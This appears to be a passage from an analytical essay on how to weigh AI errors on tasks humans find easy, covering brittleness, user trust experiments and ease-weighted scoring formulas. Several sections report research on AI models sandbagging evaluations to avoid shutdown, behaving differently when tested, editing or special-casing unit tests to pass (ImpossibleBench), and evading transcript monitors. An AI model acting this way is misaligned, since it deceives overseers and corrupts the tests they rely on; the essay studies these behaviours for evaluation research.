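Adding an irrelevant passage lowered accuracy by 17.6 points on the problems that models rated easiest and by 6.1 points on those they rated hardest. Part of this difference arises because a model that never solves a problem can't do worse on it, and such cases were three times as common in the hardest group. When Akimitsu excluded them, the link between rated ease and lost accuracy weakened, and it was no longer statistically significant once Akimitsu excluded every case that a model had solved less than 20% of the time. Still, models lost a larger share of their correct answers in the easiest group (26%) than in the hardest (16%). It is plausible, but not firmly established, that irrelevant text does more damage on problems that models rate as easier.

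The ratings are also a poor measure of how easy a problem is, for models or for people. Their correlation with the models' own accuracy was only −0.185, and a third of the answers to the "easiest" problems were wrong even without the passage. Most people could not solve graduate microeconomics problems, so few of these errors would count as easy failures. Akimitsu suggests that human reviewers are least likely to check the problems that models flag as routine, but the experiment did not involve reviewers.

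The exam comes closest of these studies to testing ordinary inputs, since real requests are full of irrelevant details. Even here, a model's brittleness predicted its accuracy poorly. Claude Sonnet 4 was the least affected by the passage but only average in overall accuracy, whereas Qwen3.7 Max was the most accurate and among the least affected.

The exam also shows that brittleness can be severe on problems that are hard for people. An ease-weighted score would give errors on those problems little weight. Evaluators can measure brittleness more directly by giving a model two versions of each problem that differ only in an irrelevant detail, and reporting how often a right answer turns into a wrong one. This works at any level of difficulty and requires no estimate of h, although someone still has to confirm that the change should not affect the answer.

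## Is an easy failure a sign of misalignment?

Some easy failures look so unlike a lack of skill that people suspect a lack of effort. Their argument has four steps:

1. The system solves tasks that are much harder than this one.
2. So it could have done this one.
3. It failed anyway.
4. So the cause was its aim and not its ability.

The second step of this argument doesn't follow from the first, because "harder" here means harder for people. If the argument were sound, it would be a strong reason to penalise easy failures more. A misaligned system pursues something other than what its developers or users intend, which could affect all of its work, whereas an inability affects only the tasks that require the missing skill.

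### The definition behind the argument

The argument resembles a definition in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing computer programs. By that definition, a system is misaligned if it is "capable" of a task people want it to do but "chooses" not to do it, and merely incompetent if it lacks the ability.

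An appendix makes this testable. A model is misaligned if it can produce A and can tell whether the user wants A or B, but produces B when the user would prefer A. Researchers can show that a model is capable of a task by getting it to do the task, for example with a better prompt or a little extra training, or by showing that it can do another task that requires the first.

A task that is merely harder for people does not meet that last condition. A model that multiplies long numbers by writing out every step must be able to multiply single digits, so its success with long numbers is evidence that it can multiply single digits. But no step in a proof about prime numbers requires counting mugs in a photograph, so to show that a model could have counted the mugs, an evaluator needs evidence from the same model on the same kind of counting.

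That evidence often exists for leading models, which succeeded at least once in 16 attempts on nearly every family of questions in the test by Kelly and colleagues. But read literally, the definition would count an occasional miscount as misalignment, because the model can give the right answer and no user wants a wrong one. A definition that covers both slips and wrong aims is too broad to support the fourth step of the argument. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their definition has various problems and do not offer it as final.

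The Codex experiment avoids this problem by comparing error rates under two conditions. Codex models received 158 short programming problems, each preceded by three worked examples. When the examples contained subtle bugs, the models wrote worse code than when the examples were correct, and the gap was wider for larger models. Telling the models to write correct code anyway helped only a little. Their better results after correct examples showed that they were able to write better code than they did after buggy ones.

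Even this result might reflect brittleness, since buggy examples could simply disrupt a model's ability to write correct code. Chen and colleagues considered this unlikely to be a large factor, because the public code used in training contains plenty of similar bugs. They thought Codex was better described as continuing a text in the same style than as trying to help the user. If so, the failure comes from what the training rewarded, and explaining it doesn't require a hidden motive.

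### Other causes of an easy failure

A system with no misaligned aim can still fail easy cases because of random variation, limits of perception, memorised answers or refusals. An evaluator can distinguish these causes by changing one thing at a time.

| Possible cause | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Random variation | Nothing: give the model the same item many times | Most attempts succeed |
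| Limit of perception | Replace the picture with an accurate description in words | The failure disappears |
| Memorised answer | Keep the problem but change its setting | The failure disappears, and the wrong answer fitted a familiar version |
| Refusal | Remove any wording that resembles a harmful request | The model had declined or broken off, and now answers |
| Misaligned aim | Keep the task but change what seems to depend on the result | The model fails mainly when failing would serve some purpose |

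The last comparison is the hardest to interpret because mentioning consequences also changes the prompt's wording, and in Akimitsu's economics exam an irrelevant passage was enough to lower accuracy. An evaluator would therefore also need to test neutral changes of about the same size, to see how much the model's accuracy varies when consequences aren't mentioned.

A failure is evidence of a misaligned aim only if such an aim would make that failure more likely. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2025) works out mathematically when a purposeful system would sandbag, or deliberately underperform on a test. In the paper's model, a system takes a series of tests of dangerous behaviour. It benefits from dangerous actions, but evaluators shut it down or retrain it if its total score reaches a limit. If it stays below the limit, they release it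 and it can act freely. The best strategy is often to hold back during the tests. In a simulation with 50 rounds and a lenient limit, the system took its preferred action for roughly the first five to ten rounds, then switched to a mixture of less rewarding ones.

This calculation is about an ideal agent and doesn't show how common such behaviour is in real systems. But it suggests looking for deliberate failure in tests where a high score would count against the system. Miscounting mugs doesn't help a system in that way, and it attracts attention, which a system with something to hide would presumably want to avoid.

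A score above chance does not rule out deliberate failure, at least for small language models. Psychologists who suspect a patient of faking a memory problem sometimes use questions with two options. Someone who scores well below 50% must have known many of the answers and avoided them. In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) tried this idea on three small language models by telling them to underperform on ten-option questions. Two largely ignored the instruction, and none scored below the 10% expected from guessing in any of the four subjects.

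### Odd patterns of right and wrong answers

An evaluator can look at the whole pattern of answers instead of a single failure. A person-fit statistic measures how far a test-taker's pattern of right and wrong answers departs from what their ability predicts. Model A from the first worked example, which missed ten easy items and no hard ones, would fit very badly. In tests of people, such patterns can be a sign of cheating or carelessness.

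*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah et al., 2026) tested whether the statistic can detect a model that changes its behaviour under evaluation. The test used 196 harmful requests, and refusal counted as the right response. A request counted as easy if most models refused it. The researchers told some models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. Depending on the condition, the instruction applied to every request, only to the type of harm that the model was worst at refusing, or only to requests containing a particular phrase.

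The researchers set the threshold so that the statistic would flag 10% of ordinary models. It flagged 90% of runs in which models became more cautious about one type of harm and 97% of those in which they reacted to the phrase. It flagged only 35% of runs in which models became more cautious about everything, because such a model gives much the same answers as one that was always cautious. Its estimated "ability" rises to match its behaviour, so few of its answers look unusual.

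Comparing a model with its own earlier results worked better for these uniform changes and caught 84% of them. Together, the two methods caught 94% to 97% of each kind of change. But the comparison needs an earlier record of the model's normal behavior, which a new model may not have. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also warn that models following a prompt might be easier to catch than models that adapt their answers to avoid detection.

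These results are only indirect evidence about easy failures, because the experiment imitated a system that acts more safely when tested, and no model had to give wrong answers to easy questions. A flag is also weak evidence by itself if the behaviour is rare. If ten of 1,000 models changed their behaviour selectively, a test with these error rates would flag about nine of them and 99 of the other 990, so only about 8% of the flagged models would be real cases.

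What the statistic flags also depends on whether item difficulty is estimated from AI models or from people, but neither version singles out models with misaligned aims. The researchers used the answers of other AI models, so their statistic would not flag a failure that most models share, however easy the question is for people. If the difficulties came from people, the statistic would probably flag nearly every current model on a test that mixes pictures with symbol puzzles, because jaggedness departs from the human pattern.

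Odd patterns are also common when nobody has asked a model to behave strangely. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Competency, Not Performance*, gave 71 models 1,100 multiple-choice medical questions and calculated person fit for each model on each of 11 topics. Weak models were much more likely than strong ones to show statistically odd patterns. Among the weakest results, most of the odd ones included at least three right answers to very hard questions, defined as those that fewer than a fifth of the models answered correctly.

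Lucky guesses could explain much of this. A test-taker who knows nothing will still get some of the hardest multiple-choice questions right, but the statistical model in the study assumes that a weak test-taker has almost no chance of doing so. Luo and colleagues suspect that the AI models were reacting to the surface format of the questions, but they do not settle the cause for any particular model.

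A few strong models had odd results too. OpenAI's codex-mini, which ranked third overall, got 88.5% of the easiest group of questions right but 98.1% of the next easiest. Such a pattern has several simpler explanations than deliberate underperformance. For example, the models had to reply with a single letter, and the researchers counted replies in other formats as failures, so some of the misses may have had nothing to do with medicine.

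### Hard tasks as evidence about aims

A task that a system cannot complete honestly may be better evidence about its aims than a task it should find easy. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) creates such tasks from two programming benchmarks: *SWE-bench*, in which a model fixes problems in real software projects, and *LiveCodeBench*, which has smaller, self-contained problems. Both use unit tests, short programs that check whether the code gives the expected results.

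The researchers altered the unit tests to contradict the written description of the task. In one version, they changed one expected result, for example requiring a function to return 5 where the description implied 4. In the other, they kept the correct check and added a contradictory one. They told the models to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was flawed. A model could therefore pass only by breaking its instructions. Some models edited the tests, while others wrote code that recognised a particular test and returned the result needed to pass it.

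GPT-5 passed 76% of the *SWE-bench* tasks with a changed result and 54% of those with contradictory checks, but only 2.9% of the *LiveCodeBench* tasks with a changed result. The *SWE-bench* tasks were more complex, but the models also had more tools for them, so complexity may not account for the whole difference.

For these tasks, unlike the mug question, there is evidence that the same model could have done what the user wanted. When Zhong and colleagues gave models a way to hand a flawed task to a human, GPT-5's rate of cheating on the *SWE-bench* tasks with contradictory checks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Reporting a flaw takes much less skill than devising a way around it, so inability is a poor explanation for the cheating.

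Still, the cheating rate varies with the instructions and the test setup, so it does not measure a fixed aim. On the *LiveCodeBench* tasks with contradictory checks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with one set of instructions and 1% with the strictest set. On the *SWE-bench* version, the average rate across models rose from 33% to 38% when models were allowed several submissions, with feedback on failed tests. The results are from 2025 models, and current models may behave differently.

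An ease-weighted score could miss this behaviour completely. Nobody can pass the altered tests honestly, so human ease is zero and the task gets no weight. If the evaluator instead counts reporting the flaw as the right answer, most programmers would probably succeed, though this is a guess because the study did not test people. The same task would then count as easy and get a heavy weight. The weight depends on whether the task is meant to measure coding or honesty about the result.

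Cheating is also harder to spot in complex work. AI monitors that read the models' transcripts caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on *LiveCodeBench* but only 42% to 65% on *SWE-bench*. This is another reason to weight hard tasks more when errors on them are likely to go unnoticed.

Ordinary hard questions, with no such conflict built in, are less useful for studying aims because models' errors on them are often inconsistent. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same questions at least 30 times and split their errors into a consistent part, called bias, and a random part, called variance:

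error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

Suppose a model's code passes a single unit test in a share p of attempts. If a pass is scored as 1 and a failure as 0, the average squared error is 1 − p, made up of a bias² of (1 − p)² and a variance of p(1 − p). Dividing the variance by the average squared error gives an error-incoherence of p. It is 0 if the code always fails and 0.5 if it passes half the time.

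Across science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, errors became more incoherent when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This held even between longer and shorter attempts at the same question, which had similar accuracy. In the Qwen3 family of open-weight models, the larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions and more random on the hardest ones, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Difficulty was based on how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about a question, not on how easy humans find it.

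Hägele and colleagues compare consistent errors to the pursuit of a wrong goal and random errors to industrial accidents. On this reading, large models' easy failures deserve more suspicion than their hard ones. But a model can also fail consistently because it always misreads the same picture. A blind spot explains GPT-6.2 Astra's few persistent failures in Humanity's First Exam at least as well as a wrong goal would. Repeating an item can rule out a random slip, but it doesn't show whether the model lacks an ability or is pursuing a wrong goal.

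The paper also notes an important exception to its main finding, which came from tasks with clear, correct targets. If training rewards the wrong thing, a capable model could make consistent errors because it has learned exactly what was rewarded. *ImpossibleBench* comes closer to that situation, because passing its tests is no longer the same as doing what the user asked. A hard task therefore seems to be good evidence about a model's aims mainly when it contains this kind of conflict, since difficulty alone tends to add noise.

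### Clear-cut moral cases

Some easy cases depend on what a system chooses to do and require little skill. Suppose a manager asks an AI assistant to write a letter selling expired medicine to a nursing home. This case is easy for humans in the sense that almost everyone would agree the assistant should refuse. An evaluator can check the model's understanding by asking it separately whether the sale would be wrong. If it says yes but writes the letter anyway, the failure is unlikely to come from not knowing that the sale is wrong.

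Such a failure is more direct evidence about a system's values than a miscount is, so the case for a heavier penalty is stronger here. It also shows a limit of the Codex paper's definition, which refers to what the user wants. The assistant supplied the letter the manager wanted, so it was misaligned with the intentions of its developers, who presumably did not want their system to help poison anyone.

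Evaluators still have to rule out ordinary mistakes. The model may have overlooked the word "expired" or taken the request as part of a story. It may also answer differently next time. In an example from Hägele and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 answered a question about being disconnected differently on nearly every attempt. An evaluator can therefore learn little about a model's stable values from one bad answer to a moral question, although that answer can do harm even if it is a fluke.

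A test made up only of harmful requests would also reward a model that refuses everything. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that models that did better on two tests of refusing harmful requests generally did worse on a test of harmless requests that looked harmful, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. Each clearly harmful request should therefore be paired with a harmless one that people can judge just as easily, such as a request for a letter selling medicine that is still in date. Penalizing errors on either one heavily would at least not encourage models to refuse indiscriminately.

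Even then, a single score for moral behaviour could mislead. In the same study, strictness in refusing requests was almost unrelated to truthfulness (correlation 0.01). Evaluators should report clear-cut failures separately for each kind of behaviour, because a model that reliably refuses to write the letter may still lie about whether it has finished a task.

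## How users react to easy errors

Even where failing an easy case is weak evidence about a system's ability or aims, it can change how people use the system. Someone who sees a chatbot miscount mugs may stop asking it about tax law, where it might have helped. Most experiments have found that errors on easy cases put people off more than errors on hard ones, but a large recent experiment in which people staked money found no clear difference.

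### Trust and ratings

Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, cites early work by Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006), in which participants searched for targets with an automated aid. In one experiment, the aid missed targets on either easy or difficult trials. In another, it made both misses and false alarms, either on difficult trials only or on both easy and difficult trials. People whose aid had failed on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more on the difficult trials, where they probably needed it most. Their distrust also worsened their overall performance.

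Errors on easy cases can also make a system seem less accurate than the same number of errors on hard ones. In *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023) asked 225 people to judge invented text classifiers that labeled shoppers' sentences as being about a laptop or a jacket. A sentence asking for pockets and a hood is easy to classify, while one about buying "a new cheap one" could refer to either. Three classifiers were each right 73% of the time but made their mistakes on different kinds of sentence. Mistakes lowered participants' estimates of a classifier's accuracy less when the sentences were harder for people to classify.

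This difference may arise partly because people don't notice every mistake, or don't regard it as one. If a sentence fits both products, a reader has no reason to object to either label. Participants may therefore have counted the errors they saw without giving the easy ones any extra weight. Papenmeier and colleagues also mention availability bias as a possible reason people lose trust in algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. Availability bias is the tendency to misjudge how common something is when examples come to mind easily.

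Müller had people rate a simulated system that marked pedestrians near railway tracks. Each of three experiments had 33 participants, who watched 48 short image sequences and rated the system from 0 to 100. The table shows average ratings from the first experiment.

| What the system did | Rating |
|---|---|
| Marked everyone | 95.0 |
| Missed people who were hard to see | 66.2 |
| Missed people in plain sight | 53.9 |
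| Missed hard-to-see people on the tracks, close to the train | 36.3 |
| Missed hard-to-see people off the tracks, far from the train | 81.9 |

Missing people in plain sight lowered ratings by 41 points compared with a perfect result, and missing people who were hard to see lowered them by 29. If an evaluator used these drops as penalties, an easy error would count about 1.4 times as much as a hard one. Danger mattered much more, so the ratings resembled harm weighting more than ease weighting. Missing hard-to-see people lowered ratings by 59 points when they were on the tracks close to the train, and by 13 when they were off the tracks and far away. Participants made this distinction even though they had been told in the instructions that the system could not judge danger.

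Danger may also explain some of the 12-point difference between easy and hard misses. People who were hard to see were often further away, so the train might still have had time to brake. They also tended to appear early in a sequence, whereas when the system missed someone in plain sight, it had often already found that person and then lost them. Müller acknowledges both problems. Participants gave no extra credit for finding people who were hard to see, although the diagnostic argument implies rewarding hard successes as well as penalising easy failures.

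### Human projection

Dreyfuss and Raux explain such reactions by human projection, the assumption that what is hard for people is also hard for an AI system. They write it as a weighted average:

perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × true difficulty for the AI

The user judges the AI by its own pattern of successes and failures when λ is 0, and entirely by what people find difficult when λ is 1.

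ChatGPT 3.5's success was unrelated to human difficulty on mathematics problems from TIMSS, an international school test. The problems ranged from fourth grade to high school level. People solved 67% of them on average, and ChatGPT, tested in August 2023, solved 82%. The result is now dated, but it let the researchers test whether people would project human difficulty onto ChatGPT even where doing so was clearly wrong.

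Participants in one experiment expected ChatGPT to solve about 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest, but it solved roughly 80% at every level of difficulty. In another part of the experiment, they predicted whether it would solve a hard problem, saw how it had done on a different one, and then revised their prediction. A regression on their answers implies that a failure on an easy problem lowered their estimate by about five percentage points more than a failure on a hard one, and that a success on a hard problem raised it by about 13 points more than a success on an easy one. The difficulty of a problem for humans affected people's reactions to successes more than their reactions to failures.

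Projection can make people use AI too much as well as too little. In Dreyfuss and Raux's theory, someone who projects fully (λ = 1) ends up using AI either for everything or for nothing. If the AI beats people on hard problems, this user concludes that it is more able than people and must also beat them on easy ones. Giving up on AI can also last, because a user who has stopped using it never sees the evidence that would correct a pessimistic view.

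The delegation experiment, in which the AI was better than people only at hard problems, tested part of this theory. In the first sample of 309 people, presenting the AI as a "black box" instead of a chatbot reduced overuse but did not increase the share who made the best choice, which was to use the AI for the hard problems only. This was apparently because many participants misjudged which problems people found hard. The researchers then labelled the problems "grade school" and "high school" for a second sample of only 117 people. In that sample, the black box cut overuse from 34% to 15% and raised the share making the best choice from 55% to 73%.

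Dewey, a chatbot on a parenting website, matches each question to a stored one and gives an answer that people have checked, so its failures are typically good advice on the wrong subject. In a field experiment, researchers showed 905 current or expecting parents three useful conversations with Dewey followed by two useless ones. One group saw misunderstandings that other parents had rated as fairly reasonable, such as answering a question about car seat brands with advice on where in the car to install the seat. The other group saw equally useless but stranger answers, such as a discussion of baby food brands.

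The strange answers reduced trust by 75% more than the reasonable ones did. When participants could choose between a link to the chatbot and a link to parenting articles, 39% of those who had seen strange answers chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others. Within three weeks, 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second had used it, or only about 6 and 15 people.

Weighting by human ease would not capture this reaction. The paired conversations asked the same question in different words, so h should be about the same for both, but they differed in how absurd the wrong answer looked. To reflect the reaction in a score, an evaluator would have to grade how absurd each wrong answer looks.

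### What people infer from a single answer

People do not always treat a model's error on one question as evidence about how it will do on others. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 judgements covering 79 tasks from two benchmarks. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then change their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, they left it unchanged.

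A program trained on these judgements predicted an average 46% chance that people would change their expectations after a wrong answer, and a 32% chance after a right one. For example, it predicted that a right answer to a basic question about colour would probably not change people's expectations about a complex chemistry question, but that a wrong answer was more likely to. These figures describe how often people change their expectations, not by how much, so they are compatible with Dreyfuss and Raux's finding that difficulty has a larger effect after successes.

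Vafa and colleagues then used the program to estimate how well people's expectations would match the performance of eight models. GPT-4 ranked first if users needed 50% confidence to rely on a model, but last if they needed 99%. However, the scores at 99% ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, and the program predicted what users would believe after seeing one answer. This is weak evidence that more capable models mislead cautious users more, and all eight models are now obsolete.

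People's expectations of language models may also improve with practice. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024) reports that participants were much better at predicting other people's answers than language models' answers. Ashesh Rambachan, one of the researchers, suggested this might change as people gained experience with the models.

### An experiment with money

Before collecting data for *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) registered a prediction that easy errors would reduce use more than hard ones. In their experiment, 577 American adults watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams with three to seven boxes, half of which had a complication such as a fork. The tool failed on one, three or five of the ten. Some participants saw it fail on the simplest diagrams, and others saw it fail on the most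 complex.

Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams and earned $0.50 for each success. The researchers drew a random price for each diagram, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the drawn price and used the tool. This rule gives people a reason to bid what they think the chance is worth. For example, someone who is indifferent to risk and expects to succeed half the time should bid $0.25.

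Average bids fell as the number of errors rose, from $0.27 after one error to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Difficulty had no clear effect, with average bids of $0.23 after easy errors and $0.25 after hard ones (p = 0.161). Given the margin of error, though, easy errors could still have lowered bids by about three cents more than hard ones, which is as much as the drop between one error and three.

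Two other results were in the expected direction. In survey answers, participants' expectations of AI's usefulness fell more after easy errors than after hard ones. People who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI also bid less after five easy errors than after five hard ones. The researchers had not planned this comparison between groups, so it needs a new test.

### Why the results might differ

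Anthis and colleagues distinguish between a pattern of errors that matches what users expect and one that users can easily learn. A calculator is nothing like a person, but people know what it can do and rely on it without hesitation. In the diagram experiment, failures on the simplest diagrams were unexpected, but that pattern was as easy to spot as a pattern of failures on the most complex ones. The parents who saw Dewey's strange answers had only two examples and no such rule to learn from them. If this explanation is right, scattered easy errors should put users off more than ones that follow a simple rule. The researchers propose testing this by placing errors at random or by linking them to something inconspicuous, such as unusual characters in a diagram's labels.

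The difficulty levels may simply have been too similar. Most adults could probably draw a diagram with seven boxes, even if it takes longer than one with three, so the "hard" errors may also have looked like failures on easy tasks. Papenmeier's sentences covered a wider range, from obvious to impossible.

Averaging the bids may also have hidden a reaction to the errors. Participants who learned that the tool failed on simple diagrams should have bid less for simple diagrams and more for complex ones, and those who saw it fail on complex diagrams should have done the reverse. The new diagrams included both kinds, so the two groups could have had similar average bids even if both had learned where the tool was weak.

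Familiarity could matter too. By 2026, many people had heard that AI systems can do hard tasks well and still fail at easy ones, so they may have found easy errors less surprising than participants in the earlier studies did. The result for people who rarely read about AI fits this explanation. No one has tested these explanations against each other, but under all of them, the size of the reaction would depend on the users and the setting as well as on the error.

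### Should a score reflect a mistaken inference?

A model's benefits depend on what people do with it, so there is a case for counting an absurd mistake more heavily if it leads people to abandon a system that would have helped them. Papenmeier and colleagues recommend including difficulty for people in evaluation metrics for this kind of reason. Dreyfuss and Raux also argue that developers should aim for reliability on tasks people find easy, as well as high average scores on difficult ones.

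Vafa and colleagues propose judging a model on the questions that people choose to give it. In their example, model A can do only arithmetic, while model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is easier. A user who tests both might give A only arithmetic but trust B with all three subjects. With 100 questions in each subject, A would get all 100 of its questions right and B would get 200 out of 300. B's accuracy in use would then be 67%, compared with 100% for A, even though B can do everything that A can and more.

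Whether projection is a mistake is also debatable. Dreyfuss and Raux decline to call it one, because users know little about how an AI system works and have to start from some assumption. Judging the system by human standards may be a sensible start. Someone who learned about each task separately would avoid false generalisations but might take much longer to discover where the system is useful. How well projection works depends on how closely the tasks that are hard for the AI match those that are hard for people, which varies between subjects.

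The main objection to this weighting is that evaluators should correct users' mistaken beliefs about a model. If users wrongly take a miscount as evidence that a model is bad at mathematics, a lower overall score will seem to confirm their belief. An evaluator could instead tell them that the model miscounts objects in pictures but is reliable at algebra. Madhavan and colleagues similarly recommended, based on their experiments, telling operators about an aid's specific limitations.

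Reactions also depend on factors unrelated to the model's answers. In the delegation experiment, people used the AI differently depending on whether it looked like a chatbot or a black box, even though its success rate was the same. Müller's participants rated whole sequences with obvious misses 53.9 on average, but they rated the individual images in those sequences 69.0 on average. A score based on reactions could therefore change with the model's logo or the wording of a questionnaire.

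Such a score could even reward a developer for making a model worse. If model B lost its ability to do multivariable calculus, users might trust it only with arithmetic, and its accuracy in use would rise from 67% to 100%. Whether users would be better off depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose each right answer is worth 1 and each wrong answer does harm c. Model A then provides a net benefit of 100 and B provides 200 − 100c, so A is better only if c is above 1. Accuracy in use leaves out both B's extra right answers and the harm from its wrong ones.

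The arguments on each side concern different quantities. Users' reactions help forecast how much good a product will do, even if those reactions rest on a false belief. They are not evidence of what the model can do, so including them would make a measure of ability less accurate. A measure of undetected harm already counts the damage when misplaced trust leads people to accept wrong answers. Easy errors do a separate harm when they lead people to give up on a useful system and lose its help. This happens only if people see the errors and cannot work out when to expect them.

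Evaluators can directly measure how much useful help users turn down after seeing a model make easy errors. They could show users a representative sample of the model's successes and failures, then let them decide which tasks to give it. Repeating the test with a short description of the model's weak spots would show how much of the lost help is due to the errors themselves and how much is due to users not knowing where to expect them.

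## How a weighting could be written down, and what it costs

Evaluators who want easy failures to count more have to choose a function w(h) that turns human ease into a weight. The weighted error rate is then

weighted error rate = (sum of w(h) over the missed items) ÷ (sum of w(h) over all items)

The weighted error rate is 0 for a model that misses nothing and 1 for a model that misses everything. Doubling every weight does not change the rate, so only the ratios between weights matter.

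### Choosing the function

The gentlest option is w = h, which counts an error on an item that everyone solves twice as much as an error on one that half of people solve. A steeper option is the odds of success, w = h/(1 − h), the number of people who solve the item for each person who fails it. This weight is 1 at h = 0.50, 19 at 0.95 and 99 at 0.99. A simpler option is a cut-off, where errors count fully on items above some level of ease, such as h = 0.9, and not at all below it.

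The table applies these functions to the earlier test, which has 80 items at h = 0.95 and 20 at h = 0.30. Model A misses ten easy items and model B misses ten hard ones. The last row uses a weight that decreases as items get easier.

| Weight | Share of all weight on easy items | Model A's error rate | Model B's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 80% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| h | 93% | 11.6% | 3.7% |
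| h/(1 − h) | 99% | 12.4% | 0.3% |
| Cut-off at 0.9 | 100% | 12.5% | 0% |
| 1/h | 56% | 7.0% | 22.1% |

Model A's error rate barely changes between the second row and the fourth, while model B's falls almost to zero. Every figure is an average of the model's error rates on the easy items (12.5% for A, 0% for B) and the hard items (0% for A, 50% for B), with the weights determining only how much each rate counts. Readers who have both rates can work out any row of the table, but they can't recover the two rates from a single weighted figure.

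Published formulas that weight by difficulty often do so in the same direction as the last row. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes a weight of 1/p, where p is the share of all models' attempts that solve the question. *RankLLM* (2026) also gives a model more credit for solving hard questions. Both estimate difficulty from AI models' answers and are meant for ranking models, which is easier with questions that some models fail.

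The odds weight is infinite when everyone solves an item. The Rasch model has the same problem, because for a group of people with equal ability, the logarithm of the odds is their ability minus the item's difficulty. *From Evaluated Models to Evaluation Aids* (2026) fitted the Rasch model to eight programming problems and got no finite difficulty estimate for the five that every test-taker had solved.

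A common remedy is to add half a success and half a failure to each count. With four solvers, an item that all four solve then gets odds of 4.5/0.5 = 9, and one that three solve gets 3.5/1.5 = 2.3. One person's slip would therefore cut a question's weight by almost three quarters, compared with a quarter under w = h. Humanity's First Exam has 86 seed questions that all four people solved and 50 that one person missed. A cut-off at 0.9 would drop all 50.

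### Scoring against the spread of human answers

All these functions reduce people's answers to one number per item. Researchers can instead keep the whole spread of answers, as Peterson, Battleday and colleagues did in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019). They asked 2,571 people to sort photographs into the ten classes of CIFAR10, the collection of tiny pictures used in the work on adversarial examples. The resulting dataset, CIFAR10H, contains 511,400 judgements, or about 51 for each of the 10,000 test photographs.

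An evaluator can compare a classifier's probabilities with these human shares by using cross-entropy:

penalty = −(sum over all classes of: share of people who chose the class × logarithm of the model's probability for it)

Suppose everyone sees a dog in one photograph. A model that gives "cat" 90% and "dog" 10% gets a penalty of 2.30. A model that gives "dog" 90% and "cat" 10% gets 0.11, so the mistake adds 2.20 to the penalty. In a blurrier photograph, 60% of people see a dog and 40% see a cat. The same two answers get penalties of 1.42 and 0.98, so the mistake adds only 0.44. The extra penalty is five times as large where people agree, although nobody has chosen a weight function.

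A model that matches people's answers perfectly still gets a penalty of 0.67 on the blurry photograph, because people disagree about it. Evaluators should subtract this minimum, or they will penalize the model for the quality of the photograph. Cross-entropy also depends on which mistake the model makes. If a tenth of people see a cat and nobody sees a truck, a model gets a smaller penalty for answering "cat" than for answering "truck".

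Peterson and colleagues used the human answers mainly for training. They trained eight kinds of image classifier on either the share of people who chose each label or a single correct label. Training on the shares raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on ordinary CIFAR10 pictures and from 49.4% to 51.4% on pictures that differed most from the training set. These classifiers were also much less confident when they were wrong. This is some evidence that the spread of human answers contains useful information missing from a single label.

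Cross-entropy against human answers is most suitable where human judgement is the best available evidence of the truth, as with a blurry photograph. On questions of fact, it would reward a model for sharing people's mistakes. If most people gave the same wrong answer to a quiz question, a model that gave that answer would score better than one that gave the right answer. The method also needs the model's probability for each possible answer. If a chatbot doesn't supply these probabilities, an evaluator would have to estimate them by asking it the same question repeatedly.

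### Why ease weights cancel under the Rasch model

If the Rasch model is correct, ease weights add nothing to a measure of ability. To see why, multiply together the chances of all of a test-taker's answers. The product simplifies to

chance of these answers = exp(ability × number right − sum of the difficulties of the solved items) ÷ K

where K depends on the ability and on the items in the test, but not on which of them the test-taker solved. Two people with the same number of right answers may have solved items of different difficulty. But the sum of the difficulties does not involve ability, so it multiplies the chance by the same factor for every possible ability. It can't make a high ability more or less plausible than a low one.

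The cancellation is easy to check with two items, of difficulty −2 and 3, and a test-taker whose ability is either 2 or 0. As calculated earlier, failing the easy item favours the lower ability by 6.6 to 1 and solving the hard one favours the higher ability by 5.7 to 1, so doing both favours the lower ability by 1.17 to 1. Solving the easy item favours the higher ability by 1.11 to 1 and failing the hard one favours the lower ability by 1.30 to 1, so this combination also favours the lower ability by 1.17 to 1.

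Among systems with the same number of correct answers, one that fails an easy item must have solved a harder one instead. An ease-weighted score penalizes the failure heavily but gives little credit for the harder success. If the Rasch model holds, the score is therefore a noisier measure of ability than plain accuracy.

The two-parameter model relaxes one assumption by giving each item a discrimination, a, which sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability:

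chance of success = 1/(1 + exp(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

The estimate now depends on the sum of a over the solved items, not on the number of right answers. An error lowers the estimate more on an item that separates strong test-takers from weak ones, whether the item is easy or hard. Ease weights would make sense under this model only if easy items happened to separate test-takers better.

The reverse may be true of some AI benchmarks. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) gives an example of two models with the same accuracy (0.833) but different ability estimates. The model that did better on the hard items got the higher estimate, and in that example the hard items also discriminated better. Weighting errors by how easy the items are would have put the other model ahead.

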